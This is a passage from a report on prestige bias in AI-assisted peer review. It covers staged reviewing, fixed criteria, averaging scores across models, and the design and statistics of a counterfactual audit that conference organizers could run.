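Reviewing a paper in separate stages helps a model find flaws. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 flaws in copies of 120 published papers, one flaw per copy. A single general prompt caught 43% of them, and the full multi-stage system caught 64%. But they didn't test whether the stages made the system less sensitive to status cues.

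Other experiments suggest that criteria alone won't remove the effect. A reviewer with a favorable impression of an author can give higher scores on every criterion. Sajeva and Merialdo's models scored abstracts on ten fixed criteria and still gave higher scores to famous names. Huber and colleagues' human reviewers rated the Nobel laureate's version higher on all six of the journal's questions.

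Criteria should help most when the reviewer can check the answer, for example by running code or recalculating a table. Significance is harder to check, and the AAAI-26 system caught only 45% of the planted flaws in that category. In their written comments, survey respondents most often criticized the AI reviews for judging novelty and impact badly. If models rely more on reputation when quality is hard to judge, significance scores are a likely place for prestige bias to remain.

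### Averaging several models

Suppose that adding a famous name changes each model's score for a paper by a shared amount, b, plus an amount peculiar to that model, d. With K models, the change in the average score is:

change = b + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K

As with human reviewers, averaging across models shrinks only the part of the bias that is specific to each one. If these individual biases are independent and equally variable, averaging four models halves their typical size and averaging nine cuts it to a third.

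Popov suggests averaging scores over several models but doesn't test it. His published figures show that averaging would almost eliminate one effect he measured and would not reduce another. In his first study, adding an AI model's name to the filename changed the score by −0.03 points with GPT, +0.25 with Claude and −0.16 with Gemini, an average of only +0.02. In his second study, replacing a person's name with an AI model's name changed the scores by −0.11, −0.12 and −0.13, an average of −0.12.

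Prestige bias looks more like the second case. All nine models tested by Macharla Vasu and colleagues favored higher-ranked institutions, so their average would too. That average would be less biased than Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite but more biased than Llama 3.1 8B, so a conference would reduce bias more by choosing the least biased model than by averaging all nine. It would first have to check that this model can tell good papers from bad ones.

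### An audit that an organizer could run

Before relying on a tool's reviews, an organizer can run a counterfactual audit to find out whether these remedies work for that tool. A reasonable audit would start with 200 recent submissions, ranging from clear rejections to clear acceptances, used with their authors' permission. The organizer would anonymize them, ask the model to name the authors, and replace any paper it recognizes.

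Each paper then needs five versions. One has no author details, and the other four place the same invented author at two famous universities and two lesser-known ones in the same country. Comparing the two famous universities shows how much scores move when prestige stays roughly the same. The version without author details needs as many calls as each of the others. Howell and colleagues collected 80,000 responses per prompt with author details but only 500 without, so their baseline is much less precise than the rest of their results.

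The tool should review every version five times, in random order and in separate conversations. The organizer should use the same software and upload method as reviewers will, since changing these reversed a label's effect in Popov's check. This makes 5,000 reviews, which would cost less than $5,000 at AAAI-26's prices. A tool that returns only a number would be far cheaper to test. Popov paid about $36 for 10,944 scores, though his texts were short.

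More papers are usually worth more than more calls. If M is the number of papers and n the number of calls at each level of prestige, the standard error of the average gap is:

standard error = √[(τ² + 2σ²/n) / M]

τ is how much the true gap varies between papers, and σ is how much the model's score varies when it sees the same version again. Suppose τ is 0.3 points and σ is 0.5. With 200 papers and 10 calls per paper at each level (five for each of two universities), the 95% margin of error is about 0.05 points. Making ten times as many calls per paper reduces it to 0.04. Doubling the number of papers instead reduces it slightly more, with a fifth as many calls in total.

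Extra calls are worthwhile when the organizer wants to know about individual papers. With 10 calls at each level, the margin of error for one paper's gap is about 0.44 points, which is too wide to be useful. With 100 calls, it is 0.14. The organizer could therefore use the versions without author details to find the 30 or so papers closest to the acceptance threshold, where a small bias is most likely to change a decision, and run 50 new calls for each version of those papers.

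The organizer should also plant serious flaws in copies of some papers and check that those copies score lower. If the tool gives comments but no scores, people who don't know which version of the paper each review is about can rate how favorable the review is.

The results should include the average gap with its margin of error, the numbers of wins, losses and ties, and the spread of gaps across papers, since a label can help one paper and hurt another. For papers near the threshold, the organizer should count how many decisions differ between the famous and lesser-known universities, and subtract the number that differ between identical reruns. The organizer should decide beforehand how large a gap is tolerable, say 0.1 points, and pass the tool only if the whole margin of error falls within that limit. To test a remedy such as a warning, the organizer can repeat the audit with the warning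 added and compare the two gaps. A new model, prompt or file-handling system can change the results, so the organizer should repeat the audit after any of these changes.
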